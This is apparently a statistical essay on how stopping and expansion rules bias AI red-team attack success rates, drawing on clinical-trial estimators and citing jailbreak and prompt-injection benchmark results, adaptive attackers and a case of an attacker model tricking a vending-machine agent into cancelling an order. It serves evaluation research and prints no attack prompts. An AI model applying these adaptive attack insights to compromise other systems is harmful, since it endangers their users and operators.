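More testing makes the overall bias slightly worse, though. The estimate is still zero for runs that stopped after 20 failures, while the lucky start now carries less weight in the others. With 480 added attempts, the average estimate across all runs falls from 0.35% to 0.21%.

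### Why the two biases have opposite signs

The same rule makes the rate too high among expanded runs and too low over all runs. In their 2020 paper on conditional and marginal bias, Shin and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the direction of both biases without any need to calculate their size.

Choose a group of runs, such as the expanded ones. Let $\mathbf{1}(C)$ equal 1 if a run belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and consider the quantity

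$$\frac{\mathbf{1}(C)}{N}$$

where $N$ is now the number of attempts the run actually makes. Imagine a list of the results that all 100 attempts would give, including those the team may never make. Change one failure on the list to a success and leave the rest alone. If such a change can raise this quantity but never lower it, the average rate in the group is too high. If it can lower the quantity but never raise it, the average rate is too low.

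| Group of runs | Quantity if the first 20 all fail | Quantity if at least one succeeds | Average rate in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded | 0 | 1/100 | Too high |
| Stopped | 1/20 | 0 | Too low |
| All | 1/20 | 1/100 | Too low |

The quantity is the weight each attempt receives in the pooled rate. Among expanded runs, an early success makes the run more likely to be counted, so successes are overrepresented. Over all runs, an early success leads to 80 more attempts, which cut its weight from 1/20 to 1/100, while if the first 20 attempts all fail, each keeps its weight of 1/20.

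An efficacy boundary reverses both the overall bias and the bias among runs that continue, because a good result then ends the trial and isn't diluted by later data. Shin and colleagues simulated a test with such a boundary 100,000 times and found that the biases had the signs their theorem predicts. They also analysed a comparison of two averages that could stop in either direction, and concluded that the estimated difference is exaggerated toward "the direction of decision". The same is true of the red team's rate, which is too high when the team decides to continue and too low when it decides to stop.

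The theorem assumes independent attempts, but applying it doesn't require knowing $p$ or the exact threshold. The signs would be the same under any fixed rule where an extra early success can cause an expansion but never prevent one.

### Correcting 2 in 100

The conditionally unbiased estimate is the later attempts' success rate averaged over every sequence that could have led to the same total. For 2 successes in 100 attempts, we can calculate it by counting those sequences.

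There are 4,950 ways to place two successes among 100 attempts. In 3,160 of them, both fall among the last 80, and the team would then have stopped at 20 without seeing either. That leaves 1,790. In 1,600 of these, one success is early and one is late, so the later rate is 1 in 80, or 1.25%. In the other 190, both are early and the later rate is zero. All 1,790 sequences are equally likely whatever $p$ is, so the average is

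$$\frac{1600\times 1.25\%+190\times 0\%}{1790}=1.12\%$$

For any total of $s$ successes, the same count gives

$$\hat p=\frac{\binom{99}{s-1}-\binom{79}{s-1}}{\binom{100}{s}-\binom{80}{s}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$. This is the formula in Porcher and Desseaux, with the red team's numbers put in.

The conditional maximum likelihood estimate is almost the same. Expanded runs have an average observed success rate of 2.0% when the true rate is 1.11%, so the estimate for 2 successes in 100 attempts is 1.11%.

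| Successes in 100 | Naive | Conditional maximum likelihood | Conditionally unbiased | Marginally unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 11.1% |

The correction nearly halves a rate of 2% but barely changes one of 10%. With ten successes, at least one would very probably have fallen in the first 20 attempts, so knowing that the team expanded adds little. The correction matters even less for the kidney cancer trial, which reported a response rate of 35% (6 of 17 patients). It would lower that rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But if the drug's true rate had been 5%, trials that continued would have reported an average of 9.3%.

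The marginally unbiased estimate in the last column of the table has to average to the true rate over all runs, so it raises the rate from expanded runs even though that rate is already too high. If the true rate is 1%, 82% of runs stop with an estimate of zero, so the other 18% must average 5.5% to bring the overall average to 1%. Someone who reads a single expanded run should not use this estimate.

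Porcher and Desseaux found the same pattern in their calculations for phase II trials. In one set of results, the true response rate was at the level the trial was designed to reject, and the second stage had a few more or fewer patients than planned. Among trials that continued to the second stage, the naive rate was too high by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and the marginally unbiased estimate by 8.4. The conditionally unbiased estimate was, on average, within 0.1 points of the true rate.

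Those results also suggest that a red team could run slightly more or fewer attempts than planned and still use the correction. In the study, the second stage ranged from two patients fewer than planned to five more. The change in number has to be unrelated to the results, however, as when patients drop out for other reasons. Porcher and Desseaux don't cover trials in which the first stage determines the size of the second, which they say need new methods.

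In the cannabis trial, the conditional correction made the typical error about 1.5 times as large. Here it increases the error much less, because 80% of the attempts come after the decision to expand. The next table gives the root mean squared error among expanded runs, in percentage points.

| True success rate | Naive | Conditionally unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| 2% | 1.56 | 1.47 |
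| 5% | 2.17 | 2.26 |

For a robust system, then, the correction removes the bias and reduces the typical error, though at 5% it slightly increases that error. On these assumptions, I see little reason for a team with this rule to publish only the naive rate.

The method also extends to a team that begins with several attacks. *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests* derives conditionally unbiased estimates for studies that try several diagnostic tests in the first stage and choose among them by a fixed ranking rule. A red team could do the same with attack methods, trying each 20 times and then running more attempts with only the most successful. It would need to write down the minimum number of successes and the ranking rule, including how to break ties.

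### What does a corrected rate of zero mean?

If the team gets only 1 success in 100 attempts, both conditional estimates are exactly zero. This looks like a mistake, because the team couldn't have succeeded even once if the true success rate were zero.

The team expanded, so at least one of the first 20 attempts succeeded. With only one success in total, it was among those 20, and all 80 later attempts failed. The conditional estimate is zero because it already takes the expansion as given, which required one success, and the data contain no others.

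Every conditionally unbiased estimate has this problem. Suppose the true rate is one in a million. Hardly any teams would expand, but nearly all that did would finish with exactly 1 success in 100 attempts. For their estimates to average one in a million, the estimate for 1 success in 100 must be practically zero. Since the same estimate must also work for even smaller true rates, it must be exactly zero.

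The corrected rates are right on average, but a corrected rate of zero is a poor estimate on its own. If the true rate is 1%, about 41% of expanded runs finish with a single success and get a corrected rate of zero. The other 59% get corrected rates that average 1.7%, so the overall average is 1%.

Porcher and Desseaux describe an exact interval that uses only the probabilities among trials that continued. For 1 success in 100, the corrected estimate is 0%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 4.0%, so a true rate of 1%, or even 3%, is compatible with the result. Reporting 0% without the interval would be more misleading than reporting the naive 1%.

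Whether an estimate near zero is believable depends on how many other teams were testing. Suppose 500 teams each test a system whose true success rate is 0.01%. On average, one of them gets a success in its first 20 attempts. That team expands its test, almost certainly finds nothing more, and reports 1%, a hundred times the true rate. If the other 499 never publish, the conditional estimate of zero is much closer to the true rate.

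Now suppose only one team ever tested the system. If the true rate were 0.01%, the team would have had only a 1 in 500 chance of expanding its test, so the early success is good evidence that the rate is higher. The conditional estimate discards this evidence. The ordinary likelihood, which includes it, peaks at 1% but is so flat that rates well above or below 1% are also plausible.

In either case, the team has shown that the failure is possible, and a developer can use that one success to start fixing it. The correction only changes the estimate of how often the failure happens.

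No correction can remove the conditional bias for a team that stops after 20 straight failures. Porcher and Desseaux point out that when $r_1=0$, a trial that stopped early can have only one result, no responses. It therefore has only one possible estimate, and a single number can't be right on average for every value of $p$. The run is still evidence against a high success rate, since a true rate of 14% would produce 20 straight failures only about one time in twenty.

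### Stopping at the first success

A team that only wants to know whether an attack can work may stop as soon as one attempt succeeds. If that takes $n$ attempts, the naive rate is $1/n$. By the formula given earlier for this rule, the naive rate averages 15.8% when the true rate is 5%.

Conditioning on when testing ended doesn't help here, because the stopping time determines all the data. If the team stopped at attempt 30, there must have been 29 failures and then a success. Given the stopping time, this result has probability 1 whatever $p$ is, so the conditional likelihood is flat. Under the 20-then-80 rule, by contrast, the stage at which testing ended leaves most of the data undetermined.

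An estimate can still be right on average over all possible stopping times. Let $g(n)$ be the rate that a team reports after stopping at attempt $n$. The chance of stopping there is $q^{n-1}p$, so an unbiased rule needs

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g(n)\,q^{n-1}p=p$$

Dividing by $p$ leaves $g(1)+g(2)q+g(3)q^2+\dots=1$. This has to hold for every $q$, so $g(1)$ must be 1 and all the others must be zero. The only unbiased method is therefore to report 100% if the first attempt succeeds and 0% if it fails, whether the team needed two attempts or a thousand.

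The problem goes away if the team waits for a second success. J. B. S. Haldane worked this out for counting blood cells. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), Haldane noted that a count of 1,000 cells might put one type at 20 ± 1.3% and another at 1 ± 0.31%. The first figure is needlessly precise for many purposes, and the second can't be told apart from 2%. The remedy is to go on counting until a fixed number of the rare cells have turned up. If testing stops at success number $m$, and this happens at attempt $n$, then the unbiased estimate, as proved in Haldane's *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), is

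$$\hat p=\frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

Under the stopping rule, the last attempt is always a success, so it carries no information about $p$. Dropping it leaves $m-1$ successes in $n-1$ attempts. For a team that stops at its second success and reaches it at attempt 100, the estimate is 1 in 99, or 1.0%.

Tarafdar, Sultana and Sinha (2020), in *Unbiased Sequential Binomial/Trinomial Parameter(s) Estimation*, get the same result from a general method of counting paths. A path is an order of successes and failures that reaches an endpoint without the rule stopping the test earlier. They count the paths to the actual endpoint, then the paths to an endpoint with one success fewer under a rule that also stops one success sooner, and divide the second count by the first. For Haldane's rule, the first count is $\binom{n-1}{m-1}$ and the second is $\binom{n-2}{m-2}$, which gives $(m-1)/(n-1)$.

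Path counting also works when attempts are limited, as they are for real red teams. Suppose a team stops at its second success or after 100 attempts, whichever comes first. If it reaches the second success, Haldane's estimate applies. If it runs out of attempts with one success or none, the unbiased estimate is the ordinary success rate, 1% or 0%.

An estimate from two successes is still very rough. Haldane's formula for the variance is approximately $m(n-m)/[n^2(n-1)]$, which makes the standard error in the example about 1.4 percentage points, more than the estimate. Haldane calculated that getting a standard error of a tenth of the true rate $p$ requires counting $100(1-p)$ of the rare cells. For a red team with a 2% success rate, that is 98 successes, or about 4,900 attempts.

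The method's advantage is that its relative precision depends mainly on $m$, which the team chooses, and hardly at all on $p$, which it doesn't know. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2010) cites results showing that, with three or more successes and under certain conditions, a team can choose a factor in advance and guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the estimate is within that factor of $p$, however small $p$ is.

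### Has a red team used these corrections?

Searches for papers published since 2025 found no red team that had applied a conditional correction or Haldane's estimate to its success rate, but they found three pieces of work that come close.

The work with the most similar method is on A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. *Let Them Peek* (2026) proposes group sequential designs for these tests. It warns that estimates are biased after a test stops, and recommends either a conditional estimator that accounts for the boundary or Bayesian shrinkage towards zero. It also says that when a test crosses its boundary, experimenters often collect a bit more data to be sure, so the real stopping times no longer match the design. It proposes having software enforce the stopping rule, which would be easy with an automated attacker but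 harder with a human red team in the middle of a promising line of attack.

The other two concern tests of AI models. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's boundary to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Using stored results for 206 models, they show that testing can often stop well before the questions run out. They widen the confidence intervals to allow for repeated looks, but report the ordinary score when testing stops. If testing stops because one model is clearly ahead, that model's measured lead will be too large on average, for the same reason as in a trial that stops for benefit.

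*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from UK AISI that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 planned trials in each of nine test settings, then compared the full score with the score at the point where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average difference in score was 0.03 percentage points, and its 97% interval lay well within the tolerance of ±2 points.

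This is good evidence that stopping for precision does little harm to benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence about red-team rates, where an error of 2 points is large. Under the 20-then-80 rule, a true rate of 1% is reported as 1.9% on average, and an error of that size would pass the test. The lowest score among the nine settings was about 5%, while several of the published attack success rates are below 1%.

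Pilditch anticipates the difficulty with rare successes. When a model has failed every attempt so far, the interval narrows very quickly, so a rule based on precision may stop before the first success, much as the red team stops after 20 failures. To delay stopping, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately. The tool makes no conditional correction. It relies on the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule doesn't affect the conclusions. That argument depends on a statistical model in which the attempts within each group are interchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

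## What if a success changes the attacks that follow?

The order of a red-team's results carries a lot of information if the team learns from its successes. A trial gives its later patients the same treatment as its earlier ones, whatever the interim results were. But a red-team that finds a weakness will usually switch to exploiting it. The later attempts then have a different chance of success, so no single $p$ applies to all the attempts.

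### One percent before, thirty percent after

Suppose each of the first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of success. If they all fail, the team stops. If at least one succeeds, the team works out why and makes $m$ more attempts with an improved attack, which succeeds 30% of the time. As in the single-rate case, 18% of runs expand, and those runs average 1.1 early successes. Their average pooled rate is

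$$\frac{1.1+0.30\,m}{20+m}$$

| Attempts added | Average pooled rate | A typical total | Naive rate | After the conditional correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 7 in 40 | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| 80 | 25% | 25 in 100 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 180 | 28% | 55 in 200 | 27.5% | 27.5% |

The system and the attacker are the same in every row, so the budget alone moves the reported rate from 18% to 28%. The correction barely changes the reported rate. Even in the first row, it removes at most 2.5 percentage points, which happens when a run ends with 1 success in 40 and the estimate drops to zero.

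It's also unclear which rate a correction should estimate. For a run of 100 attempts, the average pooled rate of 25.1% is 24 points too high as an estimate of the original attack's success rate and 5 points too low for the improved attack's. A third possible target is the average of the two rates weighted by the planned attempts, 24.2%. The pooled rate is 0.9 points above this, and only that error comes from the expansion rule. The correction misses this error too, because it treats all orders of the 25 successes as equally likely. If they were, about five successes would have fallen in the first 20 attempts, instead of the one that did, and luck would have played little part in the decision to expand.

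Chouldechova and colleagues require a threat model that includes the information available to the attacker. A success changes that information, so the attempts before and after it fall under different threat models, and their success rates estimate different quantities.

If the team recorded when it changed its attack, it can separate the two rates. The 80 later attempts give an unbiased estimate of the improved attack's 30% success rate without any correction, as long as the attack stays the same throughout them. The first 20 attempts are harder to use. Among expanded runs, their success rate averages 5.5%, and nine times out of ten they contain exactly one success, for which the conditional estimate is zero.

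### Three causes that look alike

The success rate can jump from 1% to 30% without any improvement in the attack. Suppose one target behaviour in thirty can be elicited on 30% of attempts, and the others never can. A team tries 20 behaviours once each, so each attempt has a 1% chance of success. When one works, the team stays with that behaviour, and 30% of its further attempts succeed. The log of successes and failures would look the same if the team had improved its attack instead.

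The system may also have changed. A developer's fix would normally lower the success rate, but the rate would rise if the red team got permission to switch off a safeguard halfway through.

Further testing can tell these causes apart. The table shows the success rate to expect from three follow-up tests after such a jump.

| Follow-up test | If the attacker learned | If behaviours differ | If the system became weaker |
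|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first 20 attempts unchanged | Low | Low | High |
| Give a new attacker the behaviour that broke | Low | High | High |
| Give the same attacker new behaviours | High, if the lesson carries over | Low | High, if the change affects them |

Changing the attack can also produce a false jump in the reported success rate by changing the judge's error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some attacks provoke garbled or invented answers, which automated judges tend to misclassify as successes. Suppose the true success rate is 1% throughout and the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes. If the judge labels 1% of failures as successes before the change and 10% after it, the reported rate rises from 1.9% to 10.8%.

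### Differences between behaviours

The clearest evidence that behaviours differ comes from a test in which neither the attacker nor the system could change. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a Gray Swan benchmark built from attacks people wrote in an earlier competition. Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked on several models, then measured how often an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Because the attacks were already written, nobody could improve them in response to the model's answers.

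Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the results from Anthropic's chart. The table compares these results with the rates expected if every attempt independently had the same chance of success.

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 | Within 10, if chances were equal | Within 100 | Within 100, if chances were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
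| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | 100% |

For Opus 4.5, the equal-chance formula is only moderately wrong at 10 attempts, but at 100 it predicts near-certain success, while the attacker fails more than a third of the time. It fits the data much better to assume that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest. This gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. These figures don't rule out success in some of the remaining 37% after many more attempts.

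On that simple model, even without any learning, a success raises the expected success rate of the next attempt on the same case from 4.7% to 7.5%, because it suggests that the case is a weak one. This increase is much smaller than the thirtyfold one in the invented example, so differences between behaviours need not be as extreme as they are there.

The 63.0% seems to cover both direct attacks by a malicious user and instructions hidden in outside material. In its later card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives 16.5% within 100 attempts for hidden instructions alone, after Gray Swan corrected some grading errors. The mix of attacks therefore greatly affects the rate, even for the same model and number of attempts.

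### When the attacker adapts

Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5 used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan that combines automated search and training with human guidance. With extended thinking, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and 10.0% of scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 45% of scenarios would have had one. Without extended thinking, the observed rates were 0.7% and 17.5%, and the same calculation gives 75%.

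An adaptive attacker can also produce these gaps, even when every scenario is equally hard. Suppose the attacker makes 20 attempts in each scenario, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding until the first success in that scenario and a 30% chance afterwards. The attacker will break 18% of scenarios, and 3.6% of all attempts will succeed. Applying the equal-chance formula to that 3.6% would predict that 52% of scenarios break. The formula fails because successes cluster, which can happen in weak scenarios or in the attempts that follow a discovery.

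The browser test in the Opus 4.6 system card is ambiguous in the same way. The attacker had 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, and 18.8% of scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that second figure would be 48%. In the scenarios with at least one success, roughly a third of attempts succeeded. A red team that kept testing only those scenarios would report a rate near 30%, and a reader couldn't tell whether the team had found weak scenarios or got better at attacking them.

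*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a partly controlled test of learning. Zhang and colleagues split five conversational attacks into parts and swapped the parts while holding the rest fixed. The part that writes the next message made the most difference. The strongest message-writers came from the two attacks that write each message in light of the model's earlier answers, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that making better use of the answers may explain the gap. That would be learning within a conversation, though the message-writers may also differ in other ways.

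An attacker can also learn from attempts that the red team doesn't count, as did the one that had already practised on Anthropic's coding scenarios. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red first refined its attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. The clinical equivalent would be adjusting a drug on one group of patients and then reporting the response rate only for the next group.

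### When the target changes

Changes to the target are easier to identify, because developers usually know when they make them. Anthropic tested new safeguards for its browser extension against the same type of adaptive attacker, which had 100 attempts in each environment. For Opus 4.5, the success rate was 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones.

Suppose a red team makes 20 attempts against the old safeguards, and a success prompts the developer to install new ones before another 80 attempts. Runs extended this way would have an average success rate of 3.0%, which matches neither system's rate. For 3 successes in 100 attempts, the conditional correction gives 2.2%, still well above the new system's rate of 1.4%. Users of the current product need the new system's rate, which the red team can estimate directly from the attempts made after the fix.

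An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, so the drop is weak evidence about other attacks, as is the 0% success rate that OpenAI measured after blocking its best jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

### The same model with a different attacker

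A red-team success rate can depend more on the attacker than on anything else, whereas a drug's effect is supposed to depend on the drug. In Anthropic's first computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, no attack succeeded. The percentages in the card suggest 14 scenarios, which at 200 attempts each would mean 2,800 failures. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate would be about 0.1%.

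The tight limit of 0.1% applied to only one attacker. Anthropic then got a stronger one from Gray Swan. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports that this attacker succeeded against the same Opus 4.5, again with extended thinking, on 28.0% of single attempts and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

The new attacker also reversed a comparison. The old attacker succeeded on 14.2% of single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and 28.4% without it, so extended thinking seemed to help. The new attacker succeeded on 41.8% with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. This casts doubt on using a fixed attacker's success rate as a general ranking.

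OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%, in a replica of the Gray Swan competition with scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. The number of attempts may account for part of this gap. Dziemian and colleagues found that participants in the original competition broke at least 35% of the behaviours on every model, including GPT-5.1. OpenAI's 13% must therefore come from a different count, perhaps with fewer human attempts per scenario. GPT-Red's 84% would still be far above 35%, but the two figures don't give a fixed ratio of GPT-Red's skill to that of human attackers.

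Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this dependence systematically with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part, and ran four automated attacks on 50 harmful behaviours. To compare the two models in a pair, they used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their median curve for the share $r$ of behaviours broken is

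$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=1.73\,d-0.79$$

where $d$ is the log-odds of the attacker's test score minus the log-odds of the target's. If both models score 62%, $d$ is zero and the curve gives 31%. If the attacker scores only 40%, the same target breaks on about 9% of behaviours. Some early Llama models were much harder to break than the curve predicts, so general ability is only a rough guide to how well a model resists.

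Panfilov and colleagues used automated attackers that started afresh on each behaviour, but they note that people carry a newly found exploit from one behaviour to the next. A human red team's attempts on different behaviours are therefore not independent either, and its success rate may depend on which behaviour it attacked first.

### Budgets and rankings

The search budget affects automated attacks even when their method stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran their five attacks on 159 harmful behaviours under two budgets. The large budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target, while the small one allowed 10 and no restarts. They also counted how often three judges all agreed that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the share of behaviours elicited from GPT-5.

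| Attack | Large budget | Small budget | Small budget, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

A different attack ranks first in each column, and FITD drops from first to last when the other two judges have to agree. Across the four models tested, moving from the large budget to the small one changed the success rate by between +5 and −36 percentage points. Crescendo's rate barely changed, while the rates for attacks that rely on restarting or backtracking fell a lot.

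Under the 20-then-80 rule with a single $p$, the bias among expanded runs could never exceed one percentage point. Here, changing the budget moves the rate by up to 36 points. Changing the budget also changes the estimand, so this difference isn't bias and a correction shouldn't remove it.

### The competition's straight lines

The best evidence against this comes from the Gray Swan competition. Dziemian and colleagues plotted cumulative successes against attempts, and the curves are roughly straight lines for all 13 models. If a discovery usually raised the success rate from 1% to 30%, and other participants soon caught up, the lines should have curved sharply upwards. If the competition had ended halfway, it would have reported much the same rate for most models, so the budget did not determine the result as it does in the two-rate example.

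A constant average rate therefore seems a fair description of a large crowd with free choice of targets, but individual participants' rates may still have changed. Suppose everyone makes 100 attempts, with a 1% chance of success on each of the first 50 and 11% on each of the rest. If new participants keep arriving at a steady pace, then after a short start-up period about half the attempts at any moment come from participants in their first 50. The pooled rate stays at 6%, although each participant's success rate rises elevenfold after 50 attempts.

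Switching targets can also hide learning. A participant who has just broken an easy scenario may move on to a harder one, which can keep the success rate level even as the participant improves. The competition introduced its scenarios in waves, which may also have offset some of the participants' progress.

The organisers counted attempts after removing exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and behaviour, which probably straightened the lines further. A participant who found a working attack and repeated it 80 times would have added one attempt to the count. The plot therefore can't show exact repetition, the most extreme form of exploiting a discovery, though it can include slightly altered copies.

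The lines do bend in places. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models, successes came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies and reapplied them. Sharp bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of attacks that worked in many scenarios. Besides the 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, the analysis found four smaller families, three of which also came from one person each. These patterns would fit learning by a few skilled attackers, although the organisers can't be sure what prompted each attack.

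A direct test would examine the order of one participant's attempts on one scenario and one model, with the duplicates put back. If the chance of success never changed, all orders of the same successes and failures would be equally likely. Two successes in 100 attempts would fall at position 50.5 on average, and learning would make them come later. Comparing each sequence only with its own reorderings prevents differences between scenarios, models and people from affecting the result.

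Even this test depends on why the participant stopped. If participants tend to stop as soon as they succeed, the last attempt will usually be a success, which looks like learning. If they stop at a set number of successes, the analyst can drop the final one, as Haldane's estimate does, and all orders of the remaining attempts are equally likely again. There is no such simple correction when participants stop because they are bored or because the last few answers looked unpromising.

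## What if nobody wrote down when testing would expand?

Suppose nobody learns anything during the test, neither the attack nor the system changes, and every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success. A team makes 20 attempts, sees a success, carries on, and finishes with 2 successes in 100. With a written rule, the conditional correction lowered this rate from 2% to 1.12%. But this team has no rule and just decides to continue after looking at its first 20 results.

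### The runs that didn't happen

Bias is an average over the runs that could have happened, so calculating it requires knowing how long the team would have tested after every possible set of early results. We know only that one set of results led to 80 more attempts. The team might have stopped after 20 failures, or made another 30 attempts before stopping. It might have required two successes to continue if it had been busier that week.

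The bias depends on which rule the team used to expand testing. At a true success rate of 1%, the average measured rate in expanded runs is 1.9% if the team needed one success in the first 20 attempts to continue, and 2.9% if it needed two.

Robertson and colleagues note that the mean-unbiased estimators in the trial literature all require boundaries and decision rules specified in advance. Asking the testers for their rules afterwards is a poor substitute, because they can only guess what they would have done after 20 failures, and they would be guessing with the result already known.

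### One result under six rules

One thing an analyst can do is to suppose several rules and calculate the conditionally unbiased estimate under each.

Take the rule that the team makes 50 attempts and adds another 50 if at least one succeeded. There are 4,950 ways to place 2 successes among 100 attempts. In 1,225 of them, both fall in the second half, so the team would have stopped before reaching them. That leaves 3,725. In 2,500 of these, there is one success in each half, and the later attempts have a success rate of 1 in 50, or 2%. In the other 1,225, both successes are early and the later rate is zero. The estimate is the average later rate:

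$$\frac{2500\times 2\%+1225\times 0\%}{3725}=1.34\%$$

The table gives the same calculation for other rules, and for a run with 10 successes.

| Supposed rule for going on to 100 attempts | Estimate for 2 in 100 | Estimate for 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in the first 10 | 1.06% | 9.5% |
| At least 1 success in the first 20 | 1.12% | 9.7% |
| At least 1 success in the first 50 | 1.34% | 10.0% |
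| At least 2 successes in the first 20 | 0% | 9.1% |
| No success in the first 20 | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Always make 100 attempts | 2% | 10% |

The fifth row describes a team that stops once it has broken the system and keeps trying if it hasn't. For that team, the correction raises the rate. So without the rule for when testing expands, we don't even know whether the correction should raise or lower the rate.

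A table like this is useful as a sensitivity check, because a conclusion that holds in every plausible row doesn't depend on the missing rule. With 10 successes, the rules that expand after success all give estimates between 9% and 10%, so a reader who is sure that the team expanded because it was succeeding can mostly ignore the missing rule. The order of the results can also eliminate rows. If the successes came at attempts 14 and 71, the first, fourth and fifth rules are impossible, because the team would have stopped earlier under each. The remaining estimates run from 1.12% to 2%.

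The table doesn't show which of the remaining rows is right, and a developer and a critic would probably choose different ones. Its range also can't replace a confidence interval. Even if the team had always planned 100 attempts, the usual exact 95% interval for 2 successes would run from 0.2% to 7.0%. Chance therefore matters more than the choice of row for a single run, though the choice becomes more important when someone averages many such runs.

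A rule doesn't have to be strict. Suppose the team always continues after an early success, and continues after 20 failures with probability $c$. Giving the sequences with two late successes a weight of $c$ changes the estimate for 2 in 100 to

$$\frac{20+79c}{1790+3160c}$$

This is 1.12% when $c$ is 0, 1.32% when it is 0.1, 1.77% when it is 0.5 and 2% when it is 1. If the team always looks at its results after 20 attempts, the only unknown is how often it would have persisted after failing. A team could estimate this from records of many earlier tests, although its habits may differ between systems.

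### What flexible trials still need to know

Some trials also lack a complete rule for adapting. *Estimation in Flexible Adaptive Designs* (Brannath, 2007) distinguishes trials that adapt by a rule set beforehand from flexible trials, whose investigators may change the second stage without having said how. Statisticians can still control a flexible trial's risk of a false positive if they fix in advance how they will combine the evidence from the two stages. Estimating the size of the effect is harder. Brannath writes that the bias is unknown if the adaptation rule is unknown.

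The most promising answer for red-teams is a 2001 method by Coburger and Wassmer, which Robertson and colleagues describe. It conditions on the stage at which the trial ended and the sample sizes of the stages up to that point. Nobody can compute the marginal bias in such adaptive trials, because it depends on the sample sizes that investigators would have chosen after results they never saw. The conditional bias concerns only the path that the trial took, and Coburger and Wassmer could approximate it. In *Sample Size Reassessment in Adaptive Clinical Trials Using a Bias Corrected Estimate* (2003), they went on to use a bias-adjusted estimate during a trial to choose the size of the next stage more accurately.

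This reduces what an analyst must know, but the analyst still needs the number of observations at each look and the boundary that decided whether the trial continued. For the red-team, those are the 20 attempts and the one success needed to continue, which are exactly the values that differ between the rows of the table.

The estimate may also depend on what the team would have done after a different early result. *Conditional Estimation in Two-stage Adaptive Designs* (Broberg and Miller, 2016) studies trials that increase their sample size if the interim result is promising but keep the planned size if it is very promising. Its estimators need both cut-offs. Among trials that increased their size, the naive estimate is too high on average if the true effect is below the midpoint of the two cut-offs, and too low if it is above. Similarly, suppose a red team continues to 100 attempts after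 exactly one early success, but to 500 after two or more. Then a run with 2 successes in 100 must have had one early and one late, and the estimate is 1.25% instead of 1.12%.

Another approach is to work out the worst case. Graf, Gutjahr and Brannath (2015), in *Precision of maximum likelihood estimation in adaptive designs*, call estimation without a fixed adaptation rule an unsolved issue and look for the rule that would bias the naive estimate most. Investigators would raise the estimate most by stopping right after a lucky first stage and recruiting as many patients as they could after an unlucky one, while doing the opposite would lower it.

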